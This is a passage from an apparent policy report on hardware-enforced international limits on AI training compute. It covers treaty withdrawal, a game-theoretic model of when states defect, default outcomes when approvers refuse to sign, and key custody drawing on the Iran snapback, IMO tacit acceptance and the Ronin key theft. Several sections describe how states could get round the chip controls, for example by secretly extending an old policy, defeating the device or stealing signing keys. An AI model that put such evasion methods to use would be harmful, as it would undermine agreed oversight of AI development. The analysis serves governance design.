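In 1982 the parties used this procedure to adopt a moratorium on commercial whaling. Norway objected and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan objected too, later withdrew its objection under American pressure, and left the convention in 2019 to resume commercial whaling. The parties could adopt a drastic measure by majority because the states most opposed to it could opt out. A limit on AI training would achieve little if the leading developers could do the same.

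A state that cannot opt out of one decision can usually leave the treaty after giving notice. For an AI agreement without hardware enforcement, Finke recommends a notice period of four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre had taken. That would give the other parties time to respond. The period is fairly short for a treaty, and Finke places it at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied in 2010.

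International law may also limit withdrawal. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to a treaty with no withdrawal clause can normally leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. In narrow cases, a party may also leave because of a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke suggests that one likely example for an AI agreement would be a non-member state gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

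With hardware enforcement, a state could lawfully leave the agreement and still be unable to use its own chips freely. Its obligations to the other states would end with the notice period, but its chips would keep applying the installed policy and rejecting any replacement without enough signatures. If the other approvers refused to sign a release, the state's legal right to withdraw would have little practical effect at first.

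Aarne and Petrie expect such a state to regain its freedom gradually, by adding new chips without the device. If it doubled its total computing capacity every year and all the additions were unrestricted, half its capacity would be unrestricted after one year and three-quarters after two. A state that had to import its chips might get none, because the remaining parties could refuse to sell them.

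Hardware enforcement therefore binds some states more than others. For a state that cannot make advanced chips, it comes close to the outside enforcement in Maggi and Morelli's model. For a state that can make them or knows how to defeat the device, it slows exit without preventing it, and the majority would still have to consider whether an unpopular decision might drive that state to do so.

### How much loss a state would accept

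Aarne and Petrie's model of two rival blocs gives a rough idea of how much a state would put up with before it cheated. Let W be the value of winning an AI race, where the existing balance of power is worth 1. Let d be the chance of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race, and P the chance that the first state to defect goes on to win if there is no catastrophe. Defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. Neither bloc gains by defecting when

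W × (1 − d) × P < 1.

This is the source of the 75% limit on the first defector's chance of winning, since P must be below 74% if W is 1.5 and d is 10%. Aarne and Petrie's main text gives 1.5 as a minimum for W, but the formula and their appendix require it to be a maximum, because a state that valued victory more would be more tempted to cheat.

Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a middle figure for W. A state that cared only about keeping what it has would put W near 1, while one that valued every extra resource equally might put it between 2 and 10. Their 10% risk figure draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They assume that the risk would be higher in an uncoordinated race.

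The result is sensitive to these guesses. If W is 2 and d stays at 10%, cheating pays once P reaches about 56%, so a small head start would be enough. If d is greater than 1 − 1/W, cheating never pays, even for a state certain to win barring a catastrophe. With W at 1.5, that requires a catastrophe risk above 33%. The model probably also understates the temptation to cheat because it treats defeat as no better than catastrophe, whereas most governments would rather lose to a rival than see everyone destroyed.

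The model does not include a voting rule. One way to add one is to change the value a state places on staying in the agreement. Aarne and Petrie set this value at 1 because they assume that the agreement preserves the balance of power, but a state that expected to lose important votes would set it lower.

If W is 1.5 and d is 10%, defecting is worth about 95% of the value of the existing balance to a state with a 70% chance of winning. That state would stay only if it expected to lose less than about 5% of that value in votes that went against it. If its chance of winning were 55%, because the others would detect a breach and respond quickly, defecting would be worth 74% of the existing balance, and the state could accept a loss of about a quarter.

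Enforcement by chips probably gives the first defector a longer head start than verification does, so it may leave less room for majority voting when a state might be able to defeat the device. It leaves more room when a state has no realistic way to defeat or replace the device, because that state has to comply however much it loses.

Vetoes could also help persuade the leading state to join. In the same model, a state with an 80% chance of winning would join an agreement that preserved the balance only if it believed the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the lagging state could offer concessions to make joining more attractive. A veto over future limits would be an obvious concession and would cost the lagging state no money, but it would make cheating more rewarding for a state that had secretly freed its chips.

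The United States and China are the states most likely to expect to lose votes, to be able to leave, and to have a chance of defeating the device. They would probably end up with vetoes under both Maggi and Morelli's argument and Weiler's. For states that depend on imported chips, the two arguments conflict. Enforcement would make a majority rule workable among them, but it would also give each of them more reason to want a veto, and most have too little leverage to get one. They might still accept a majority rule if it protected them against the United States and China acting together.

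## When the parties fail to agree

The United States and China would probably insist on vetoes over changes to the on-chip policy. The effect of a veto depends on the default outcome, which is what the chips do if the parties reach no decision. Suppose the policy caps training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP and one approver refuses to sign any successor. If the old policy continues, the refusal keeps the cap in place. If the policy expires and the chips lock, the refusal stops every party's AI chips. If the policy expires and the chips run without limits, the refusal ends the agreement.

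### The reversion point

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) gives the standard model of this problem. A proposer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and if the other side rejects it, policy goes to a fixed fallback called the reversion point. For example, a voter who wants to spend 10 will accept any budget up to 20 if rejection means 0, but only up to 12 if rejection means 8. The worse the reversion point is for the voter, the more the proposer can get.

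The same reasoning applies to training limits if we again assume that each state prefers whichever limit is closer to its ideal in powers of ten. An approver that wants a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP will sign anything up to 10²⁶ if the chips would otherwise drop to 10²⁴, and anything up to 10²⁷ if they would otherwise drop to 10²³. If they would otherwise stay at 10²⁵, it will reject any change. A state that wants a loose limit can therefore gain from a very strict default if it writes the proposal.

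Until 1987, an Oregon school district whose voters rejected its spending proposal often had to fall back to zero or very little. The state then changed this reversion point, and from 1987 to 1990 a "safety net" let districts spend at least as much as the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that the safety net sharply limited the districts' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative. This is the effect the model predicts, though school elections are very different from arms control.

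A lockdown would also hurt some states more than others. If the leading state loses 10 units from a month without AI chips and a trailing state loses 2, the trailing state can hold out five times as long for the same loss. It might even welcome a lockdown, since the leader would stop pulling ahead.

### Update lifetimes

In Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration, each on-chip policy expires after a set period, such as three months, which the device tracks with its own clock. They suggest perhaps one month for the first versions, so that engineers can replace faulty software quickly, and longer periods later. If the owner has not installed a newer policy by the time the current one expires, the device locks down.

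If policies did not expire, an owner could ignore a stricter one and run the old one forever. Aarne and Petrie consider only requiring owners to prove which version their chips are running, with retaliation against those who fall behind. But a state could then delay installing a stricter policy until its rivals had installed it, and would be the only one still able to break the new rule. If each policy expires after three months, that advantage lasts three months at most.

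If a policy expires unless renewed, any approver can demand concessions for the signature that keeps everyone's chips running. This is most dangerous if one approver has secretly freed its own chips from the controls. By refusing to sign, it could switch off its rivals' chips, whereas under a policy that continues by default it could only hold them to the old limit.

Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the life of the current policy. A new policy would still need every approver's signature.

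### Extension by one, two or three approvers

With three approvers, the parties could require one, two or three signatures for an extension.

| Signatures needed to extend | Who can force a lockdown | Who can secretly keep an old policy alive |
|---|---|---|
| One | Only all three together | Any one |
| Two | Any two | Any two |
| Three | Any one | Only all three together |

If one signature is enough, no approver can pressure the others by refusing to sign. The old policy is in effect the default, so a veto over new policies protects the status quo. If all three must sign, any approver can threaten the other two every three months by refusing. If two must sign, one approver's refusal does no harm, but two approvers can make demands of the third by refusing together. Their own chips would lock too, so the threat is convincing only if they would suffer less than the third state or had other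 chips to use.

The last column of the table describes a kind of cheating that easy extension makes possible. Suppose all three approvers sign a policy that lowers the training limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and one signature is enough for an extension. One approver could also sign an extension of the old policy and load it onto chips in a secret data centre that had never installed the new one. Those chips could not detect that a newer policy exists, so they would keep allowing runs of up to 10²⁶ FLOP while the other two states' chips stopped at 10²⁵.

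If any e of n approvers can extend a policy, it takes n − e + 1 approvers to force a lockdown and e to extend the policy secretly. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so a rule that makes one abuse harder makes the other easier. Five approvers with a 3-of-5 extension rule do fairly well, since either abuse takes three of them. With two approvers, one state can always commit one of the abuses alone. If one signature is enough, either state can secretly extend, and if both must sign, either can shut down the other. The two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose would face this choice.

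A lockdown could also happen without any threat, if an election or a dispute over the text keeps governments from signing an extension in time. Suppose each of the three approvers independently signs in time with probability 0.95, and an extension is needed every three months. If all three must sign, the chance of at least one lockdown in a year is 46%, or 84% if extensions are needed monthly. If two signatures are enough, the chance with three-month extensions is about 3%. That figure is probably too low, because refusals would tend to come together in a crisis, which is the worst time for them.

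Aarne and Petrie suggest two technical remedies for secret extensions, to use alongside a higher threshold. Chips could report which policy they are running and block any return to an earlier one, but a state could still claim that some chips had been lost in transit and keep them in a secret data centre. Alternatively, each approver's private key could be held in a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and cannot sign two policies with conflicting lifetimes. An approver that had extended the old policy would then be unable to sign the new one, and the others would notice. They leave the details to further research.

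### The baseline ruleset

Aarne and Petrie propose a less extreme default than a lockdown. When a chip's current policy expires, the chip would revert to a restrictive baseline ruleset that always allows computation on a small enough scale. They compare this ruleset to a bill of rights because no later policy could prohibit that computation.

The baseline raises what Romer and Rosenthal call the reversion point, as Oregon's safety net did. If it allowed most uses of finished AI systems and blocked only research and development, a state's refusal to sign would no longer threaten its rivals' hospitals and banks. Aarne and Petrie think the parties might then do without an extension rule. They also think states might accept being outvoted more readily, since a state that disliked a new policy could leave its chips on the baseline. But they expect major states to reject any arrangement that could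 keep them out of frontier research indefinitely, and if the baseline blocks research, a single approver could do that to every party by refusing to renew.

Engineering is another obstacle to a baseline ruleset, which Aarne and Petrie call very challenging to build into early devices, although engineers might add one later. The first agreements might therefore have to choose between lockdown and some form of extension.

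### The return of sanctions on Iran

The UN Security Council used a default of this kind for its sanctions on Iran. Under a 2015 deal with six powers and the European Union, Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The Western powers worried that if Iran later broke the deal, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the sanctions.

Security Council Resolution 2231 solved this by making the return of sanctions the default, a mechanism known as the snapback. If a state taking part in the Iran nuclear deal notified the Council of significant non-performance, the earlier sanctions resolutions would apply again unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep the sanctions lifted. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran, because vetoing that resolution would bring the sanctions back. France, Britain or the United States could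 each restore the sanctions alone by vetoing it.

The United States tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal. It argued that it was still a participant because the Security Council resolution endorsing the deal named it as one. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, and the Council took no action.

France, Germany and Britain sent their own notice on 28 August 2025, when their right to do so was due to expire on 18 October. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran did not satisfy them. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four of the nine votes it needed; nine members voted against and two abstained. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for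 a six-month delay also got four votes. The sanctions returned on 28 September without any permanent member needing to use its veto.

Iran, Russia and China called the notice invalid, arguing that the three European states had broken their own commitments and skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes. On 18 October they declared that the whole resolution had expired. The default therefore produced a legal result that two permanent members refused to recognise, and sanctions depend on national governments to carry them out.

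Chips would apply a default whether or not anyone disputed it. A policy that expires on a fixed date leaves less to argue about than one that depends on an accusation. If the parties wanted a snapback, the chips would have to accept a signed notice in place of a legal one, and they could check only whether the signing key was on the approved list. Under that rule, the American notice in 2020 to restore UN sanctions on Iran would have worked unless the other parties had already removed the American key. An accused state would be unable to contest a false charge before its chips changed their behaviour.

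The harsh default gave the European states a strong bargaining position but did not produce a new agreement. It protected them against a Russian or Chinese veto for ten years, which helped make the original deal acceptable to the West. This protection put Iran at a disadvantage, since any relief it received could end without a vote to end it.

### Tacit acceptance in shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, changed the default for amending its treaties in the 1970s. Its early conventions required governments, usually two-thirds of them, to explicitly accept each amendment. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect, according to IMO's *Conventions*.

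The parties eventually put the amendments into a new convention, adopted in 1974. According to a list compiled by Cowley, the amendments mainly concerned fire safety, and the new convention entered into force in May 1980. Rules first adopted in 1966 therefore took fourteen years to become binding on ships.

The 1974 convention introduced tacit acceptance, under which a technical amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough governments object. Amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months. The IMO gives the steps for the air pollution part of MARPOL, the pollution convention, as follows.

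1. Two-thirds of the parties present and voting adopt the amendment. Abstentions do not count.
2. Governments have at least ten months to object.
3. The amendment fails if a third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.
4. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every party that has not objected.

This part of MARPOL has 108 parties. Suppose 50 governments formally support an amendment, 20 oppose it and 38 do nothing. The amendment would fail if it needed explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, which is 72, but it would take effect under tacit acceptance, because blocking it takes objections from one-third, which is 36. The outcomes differ because tacit acceptance counts the 38 silent governments as accepting.

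On a chip, a missing signature normally counts as a refusal, so on-chip policies would require explicit acceptance by default. Engineers could imitate tacit acceptance by letting a new policy with enough signatures take effect after a waiting period unless the chip received enough signed objections. But the chip's owner controls what reaches it, and an owner who liked the new policy could withhold the objections. The chip could require signed proof that too few approvers had objected to block the policy, but whoever issues the proof could refuse to provide it.

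### The Net-Zero Framework

Governments began to fight over tacit acceptance in October 2025, when it had been the normal procedure for about fifty years. They disagreed about the Net-Zero Framework, a set of amendments to MARPOL that would require large ships to cut the greenhouse gases they emit per unit of energy. Ships that missed the targets would have to pay, for example into a fund that would reward cleaner ships and help developing countries. An IMO committee approved the draft in April 2025, at a meeting the United States did not attend, and planned to adopt it that October.

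Before the October meeting, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy threatened sanctions, tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions against states that backed the framework, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Takes Aim at IMO and the Net Zero Framework*. At the meeting, the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed switching to explicit acceptance, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*.

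Even if the framework had been adopted, switching to explicit acceptance would probably have made its rules take effect much later, if at all. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) explains that the draft contained fixed dates that began just after the 16 months that tacit acceptance takes. Some of those deadlines might therefore have passed before the rules took effect. BIMCO, a shipping industry association, wants the IMO to keep tacit acceptance because it gives shipowners a known date to plan for.

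The committee never voted on the procedure. A Saudi motion to adjourn for a year passed by 57 votes to 49, according to King & Spalding's *Impacts of postponed IMO vote on global carbon pricing rules on shipping*. China and India voted to postpone, while Japan and South Korea, which had supported the draft in April, abstained, according to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net-Zero Framework*. A majority at the 1991 test ban conference had used a procedural vote to keep an amendment under consideration, whereas this vote delayed an amendment that its supporters hoped to adopt by two-thirds.

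In February 2026 a US transport official warned that the IMO's future was in danger if it took decisions without explicit acceptance (The Maritime Executive, *U.S. Will Stick With the IMO*, 2026). At the committee's spring meeting, 59 countries backed the framework as the basis for further work and 51 wanted to reopen it (Ship & Bunker, *MEPC 84*). Adoption would have needed 74 votes if the same 110 countries had voted.

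The IMO had reserved 4 December 2026 for a vote on adoption, but the regular committee continued its talks that day instead. Adoption is now delayed until October 2027, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*. The meeting approved a compromise outline that would probably become the basis for negotiations, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The outline would delay the measures until at least 2029 and let companies invest in projects to cut emissions, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. Governments may adopt this weaker version instead of the original, but it has no assured majority either. Tuvalu's transport minister, Simon Kofe, said his country was prepared to take the matter to the International Court of Justice.

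Tacit acceptance overcomes inertia after governments have adopted an amendment. It doesn't help them adopt one, and it may make opponents fight harder at that stage because they can no longer count on slow ratification. Opponents can also challenge the default itself, as would a party to an AI agreement that expected to lose under it. The parties should therefore settle the default at the outset and make it at least as hard to change as the training limit.

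### What the default does to revisability and credibility

The default has the same effect as the starting limit in the earlier example of five approvers. Under unanimity, the most tolerant approver decided the outcome if the limit started lax, and the most cautious approver decided it if the limit started strict. If a lax limit expires and a strict baseline replaces it, the most cautious approver decides at every renewal.

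If the old policy continues, the terms cannot change against any approver's will, but the parties may be unable to correct an outdated limit. Letting a majority extend an expiring policy has much the same effect, because a replacement still needs every signature.

Expiry into a strict baseline makes tightening easy and loosening hard. A trailing state could rely on the leader's restraint, but the leader's permission to train large models would be secure only until the next renewal. Lockdown has the same effect, more harshly, and makes the parties negotiate every few months. They might revise the limit more often, but the new terms could depend on which party could best survive without chips, which has little to do with the evidence on risk. Companies would also find it hard to decide whether to build data centres under such an agreement.

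If restrictions lapse at expiry, parties that want fewer limits gain by waiting. Finke considers an AI agreement that runs for a fixed time and then needs a vote to extend it. The expiry date would be easy to verify and has good precedents, but developers who expected the agreement to end could spend the final months preparing for a surge of training, and anyone hoping to influence the vote would know when to apply pressure. If chips enforced the restrictions, the surge could begin as soon as the policy expired.

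Tacit acceptance makes it easier to change terms when few governments strongly object. It also makes the agreement somewhat less credible, because a government that misses the deadline is treated as having accepted the change, and a small state may not have the staff to judge every technical proposal within ten months. In shipping, the right to opt out reduces this problem, but it would suit a training limit no better than the whaling convention's opt-out would.

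## From an adopted decision to a signed update

When the parties agree on a new training limit, the chips keep enforcing the old one until somebody installs a signed replacement. A treaty can merge the steps between adopting a decision and putting it into effect. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, an adjustment binds every government a few months after the parties adopt it. A hardware-enforced agreement would have four steps, and any of them could fail.

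1. Adoption: the parties approve the change under the treaty's voting rule.
2. Domestic approval: each government obtains the consent its own constitution requires, often from a legislature.
3. Signature: the approvers sign the file that contains the new on-chip policy.
4. Installation: chip owners load the file.

The chip checks only the signatures. It has no means of testing whether a vote took place or a parliament consented.

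### When the votes and the signatures differ

Suppose five states agree that any four of them can vote to change the training limit, but their chips accept a new limit only if all five sign it. Four states vote to lower the limit and the fifth refuses to sign. The fifth state may have broken the treaty, but every chip, including those in the other four states, still allows runs up to the old limit, so in practice changing the limit requires unanimity.

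If the chips require only three signatures, three states can sign a new policy even if they lost the vote or never held one. The other two states could decline to install it at first. When their current policy expired, they would have to choose between the unlawful policy and a lockdown, unless they could get an extension.

Requiring four votes and four signatures does not fully solve the problem, because a government that voted for a change may still fail to sign it, for example because its legislature objects or it loses an election. Suppose a change passes by four votes to one, the opponent never signs, and each supporter has an independent 90% chance of signing in time. The chance of getting all four signatures in time is then about 66%.

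| Signatures required | Chance of getting enough signatures | Who could change the policy without a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 95% | Any three states |
| Four | 66% | Any four states |
| Five | 0% | Only all five together |

A four-signature rule only lets four states skip the procedure, such as a notice period or an expert assessment, because they could have won a vote anyway. Under a three-signature rule, three states could impose a change that a lawful vote would have rejected. The parties therefore have to trade off the risk of an unlawful update against the risk that a lawful one never reaches the chips.

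The outvoted states might not find out about an unlawful update. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature easily proves that an approver signed a given file, but proving that the approver did not sign one would probably take evidence from every device that holds its key. Three states could sign a second policy in secret and load it only in their own data centres.

### Domestic approval in the United States

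The US Senate has to approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote, and Congress often has to pass a law to carry it out. But when Congress wrote the Montreal Protocol into the Clean Air Act in 1990, it accepted later adjustments in advance by defining the treaty to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties thereto and amendments that have entered into force".

Congress was more cautious about methyl bromide, a pesticide. After the parties moved its phase-out date up to 2005, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to follow the Protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and to be no stricter. If the parties later adopted a faster schedule, the treaty would bind the United States to it, but this provision would not let the EPA apply it domestically.

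A lawsuit over methyl bromide then tested the Protocol's ordinary decisions, which are less formal than adjustments. The United States had asked to keep using about 10,000 tonnes in 2005 for sixteen uses it considered critical. The parties deadlocked in November 2003. At a special meeting the following March, they allowed 8,942 tonnes, of which up to 7,659 could be new production, and said that governments should take existing stocks into account. The EPA allowed all 7,659 tonnes of new production. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, sued because the country's stockpile appeared to be at least as large as the whole allowance.

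The Natural Resources Defense Council lost its case. Randolph (2006), in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that decisions by the treaty's parties were not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. If they were law, Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed others to amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent, and he preferred a reading of the Act that avoided this constitutional problem. He gave the example of the United States, Germany and France ratifying a treaty to save fuel, after which their representatives agree on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour. Nobody would think that the agreement changed the speed limit for American drivers.

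Randolph also relied on what the parties did next. They met again to set the exemptions for 2006 and did not criticise the United States or open non-compliance proceedings. He took this as a sign that they regarded their decisions as political commitments to be enforced by negotiation.

The court did not rule on adjustments, which Congress had expressly included, because both sides agreed that the decisions were not adjustments. A case note, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency. 464 F.3d 1* (2017), classes the court's constitutional remarks as dicta, meaning comments that were not necessary to its result. They nevertheless attracted most of the early attention, according to *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris. Opponents of an AI agreement could use the remarks against any rule that let foreign governments change what American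 companies may do.

Enforcing decisions through chips would make the problem more serious. The decision on methyl bromide had no effect in the United States until the EPA wrote a rule, and the agency could interpret the decision as it liked. An on-chip policy with enough signatures would block an American company's training run even if no American court regarded the policy as law. The company would have to sue over its own government's signature or the law requiring it to use such chips. Randolph left the president free to make agreements that restrain the executive's own conduct within existing law. A training limit restrains private companies, so a president who signed one without support from Congress would probably face a serious challenge.

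### Domestic approval in China

Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its annual sessions, decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve many lesser agreements. Under a 1990 law on treaty procedure, an amendment goes through the same process as the original treaty. An agreement that limited what Chinese companies could compute would almost certainly go to the Standing Committee.

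The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress usually meets every two months and rarely resists the leadership, so approval would probably take months at most. China's signature would depend mainly on what its leaders wanted, while an American signature might also depend on the Senate. Chinese negotiators could reasonably doubt an American promise to sign, especially since the Threshold Test Ban Treaty took sixteen years to enter into force.

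### Approving a range in advance

A legislature could save time by approving a range instead of a single limit. Congress, for example, could let the training limit move anywhere between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP without another vote. It did something similar in 1934, when it let the president raise or lower tariffs by up to half in trade agreements, for three years at a time.

A range would meet part of the objection in the methyl bromide case, because Congress would have set the limits itself. But it would not settle whether a majority of foreign governments could choose the figure within those limits over American opposition. Randolph noted significant debate about whether the Constitution allows Congress to give such functions to international bodies. Congress could avoid the question by requiring the president to agree to each change, but that would give the United States a veto.

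The chips could enforce the range themselves. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the update process could treat a change to a number within a specified range differently from a change to the whole system. The guarantee processor would check the proposed limit against the two bounds and reject a routine update that fell outside them. This would protect a legislature better than a court could after the event, unless the approvers used the fuller procedure to move the bounds.

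The legislature would also need to set the ratio between 8-bit and 32-bit operations, or a range for it, because the parties could otherwise use that ratio to get around the bounds.

As training methods improved, the limit would eventually reach the bottom of any range. If the parties had to cut the limit by two-thirds every year to keep pace, as in the earlier example, a limit that began at 10²⁶ FLOP would reach the bottom in a little over four years, and one that began at 10²⁵ would reach it in two. A wider range would last longer, but the legislature would give up more control.

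### When to sign

The most cautious order is to ratify first and sign afterwards. Suppose five legislatures would take 2, 4, 6, 12 and 36 months to approve a change. The chips could accept it after 36 months if all five signatures were required, after 12 months under a 4-of-5 rule and after 6 months under a 3-of-5 rule. Under the 3-of-5 rule, the new limit could take effect on the other two states' chips 6 and 30 months before their legislatures had finished. A lower threshold saves time partly by removing control from the slowest legislatures, which may be the ones that examine the change most carefully.

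The approvers could instead immediately sign a policy that takes effect later, say in 90 days, and let legislatures object in the meantime. Britain has a similar rule for ratifying treaties, which normally gives Parliament 21 sitting days to object. As with tacit acceptance in shipping, silence counts as consent, so no legislature can delay the change by doing nothing, but one that is too busy to object in time loses control over it.

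There must also be a technical way for an objection to stop the update. An approver cannot withdraw a digital signature once others have a copy, and the chips will accept the file whatever a parliament decides later. The parties could let a signed cancellation stop the policy before its start date. If one approver could cancel, every state would have a veto again, but if cancellation took several signatures, a single legislature's objection would have no effect. The remaining option is for each government to withhold its signature until its own 90 days are over, which amounts to ratifying first with a deadline.

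In an emergency, the approvers could sign immediately and leave the review until later. Chips could then apply a new limit within days, but legislatures would review it only after it took effect. A legislature that disapproved could not restore the old limit without the other parties' signatures, so the emergency limit would have to lapse automatically, like the thirty-day emergency changes that Scher and colleagues propose. Aarne and Petrie generally assume that chips will not accept an earlier version of their software. Engineers would therefore have to write the date when the old limit returns into the emergency policy, for example by setting a limit of 10²³ FLOP until 1 March and 10²⁴ FLOP after that.

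Reviewing a change after it takes effect works better for tightening a limit than for loosening one. A company that loses two months of training can start again, but if the emergency policy raised the limit, a developer could finish training a larger model before the legislature voted, and the vote could not undo that.

### Signing as a duty

Signing can be a political choice or a duty that follows from somebody else's decision. The best-known example of signing as a duty is in the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Computers check that the system's answers are genuine by starting from a single key, the root key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, manages this key and uses it in formal ceremonies.

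A month or two before each ceremony, the company Verisign prepares a file of keys for ICANN to sign, so different people draft and sign it, according to CircleID (2023). At the ceremony, according to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, an administrator follows a script, a witness records any departure from it, and an outside auditor attends. Activating the signing device takes three of seven smart cards. Seven members of the internet community, called cryptographic officers, control access to these cards. ICANN tries to have at least four officers present in case one cannot take part.

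According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, the officers' main jobs are to bring the key that opens a deposit box, watch the ceremony and vouch for it to the public. They do not vote on internet policy. The 3-of-7 rule protects the root key against theft and dishonest insiders, whereas a 3-of-5 rule for states would require political agreement. Both rules can use the same mathematics, so it is easy to mistake a security threshold for a voting rule.

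The ceremonies usually take place four times a year, and at each one participants sign keys for a three-month period, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*. The ceremony of 16 July 2025 covered the last quarter of that year, which began eleven weeks later. Aarne and Petrie suggest the same three-month lifetime for updates. The ceremonies show that several people can reliably renew something every quarter when they have no reason to disagree about it, but governments negotiating a training limit would have many reasons to disagree.

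### Who should hold the keys

For a two-thirds vote to be decisive, outvoted states must have a duty to sign. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), the US Supreme Court explained that courts may order an official to carry out a specific legal duty but may not direct a choice that the law leaves to the official's discretion. Congress could therefore create such a duty by passing a law that requires an official to sign any policy that meets certain conditions. The methyl bromide ruling suggests that, without such a law, American courts would not enforce a duty that rested only on a decision of the parties.

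An international court would probably do no better. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. Congress continued to fund them, and in 1988 the appeals court in Washington rejected a suit to stop the funding. It held that a treaty cannot override a later act of Congress.

Instead of relying on national governments, the parties could give the key to an international secretariat, which would sign each update once it had certified the vote. The signature rule would then match the legal rule as long as the secretariat was honest. But a thief or a hostile government would need only one key to change every chip, and the major powers doubt that any institution could be neutral enough to hold it.

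The chips could instead require signatures from the secretariat and from three of the five governments. This would prevent the governments from changing the policy without a certified vote and the secretariat from changing it alone. However, the secretariat or any three governments could still block a lawful change by refusing to sign.

A state could also divide its own key. The United States might give one share to the president and another to an official who answers to Congress, and require both for a valid signature. A judge could hold a share and release it once the government had completed the legal steps. The signature would then depend on domestic approval, but if it were missing, foreign governments might not know who had withheld it.

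Dividing the key also guards against losing it. If all five approvers must sign and one loses its only key, the parties can never change the policy, because replacing the lost key is an update that needs all five signatures. The domain name system has a separate backup for this purpose. According to BTW Media, recovering certain master material takes five of another seven people, who hold shares of a recovery key.

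### The loss at the Ronin network

Ronin is a network for moving cryptocurrency used in an online game. In March 2022, withdrawals needed approval from five of its nine validators, who held the signing keys. An intruder obtained five keys that month and took 173,600 units of the cryptocurrency ether and 25.5 million tokens linked to the dollar. The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation, according to Ronin's *Back to Building*.

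Sky Mavis, the company behind the network, held four of the nine keys. Another organisation held the fifth, but had let Sky Mavis sign for it during a busy period in late 2021. The arrangement ended that December, but nobody withdrew the permission. An intruder who breached only Sky Mavis could therefore collect the five signatures needed for a withdrawal. The network accepted the thief's withdrawals because the signatures were valid, and Sky Mavis took six days to notice the theft.

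Several approvers might keep their signing keys in devices from the same supplier, or a small state might ask an ally to look after its key. An intrusion at one place could then produce enough signatures to replace the on-chip policy, even though no government had agreed to the change. The parties would need to know how many separate organisations an intruder would have to breach, check that temporary permissions had ended, and publish every signed update so that an unexpected one stood out.

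Sky Mavis said after the theft that it would require eight of nine validators to approve withdrawals, according to Fortune (2022). This made theft harder, but it also let any two validators block all withdrawals, so a company that still held four keys could block them alone. Ronin also added validators and planned to have more than a hundred eventually, which would reduce the company's share of the keys.

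### Installing the update

A valid signature has no effect until chip owners load the file. ICANN's replacement of the root key shows how long this can take even when nobody objects. ICANN planned the first replacement for October 2017 but postponed it by a year because signals from some systems suggested that they did not yet have the new key. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, explain that the delay gave ICANN time to contact the software developers and operators who had not updated. The next replacement was also delayed, partly because the pandemic disrupted the ceremonies and partly because the devices holding a key made in 2023 had reached the end of their supported life.

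ICANN published the current key in January 2025, 21 months before using it. ICANN (2026) warned in May that operators who failed to update might leave their systems unable to look up addresses. The change went ahead as planned on 11 October 2026, although ICANN received reports that it had affected some systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain name registry. ICANN plans to revoke the old key in January 2027. There would be far fewer data centres with AI chips to update, and they would be easier to reach, but some of their owners would have a reason not to install a stricter limit.

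Petrie and Aarne describe one remedy, a licence that each chip must renew periodically to keep running. The licence names the oldest version of the policy that the chip may use, and a chip with an older version stops working until its owner updates it. The licence is a file that can be delivered by any route, so the chip does not need an internet connection. As with update lifetimes, a shorter licence period would leave owners less time to ignore a new limit, but it would burden operators, especially at secure sites that keep their chips offline.

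Whoever signs the licences could also stop every chip without any vote on the policy. If the licence issuer named a version that the approvers had never signed, each chip would stop when its current licence ran out.

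## Different rules for different terms

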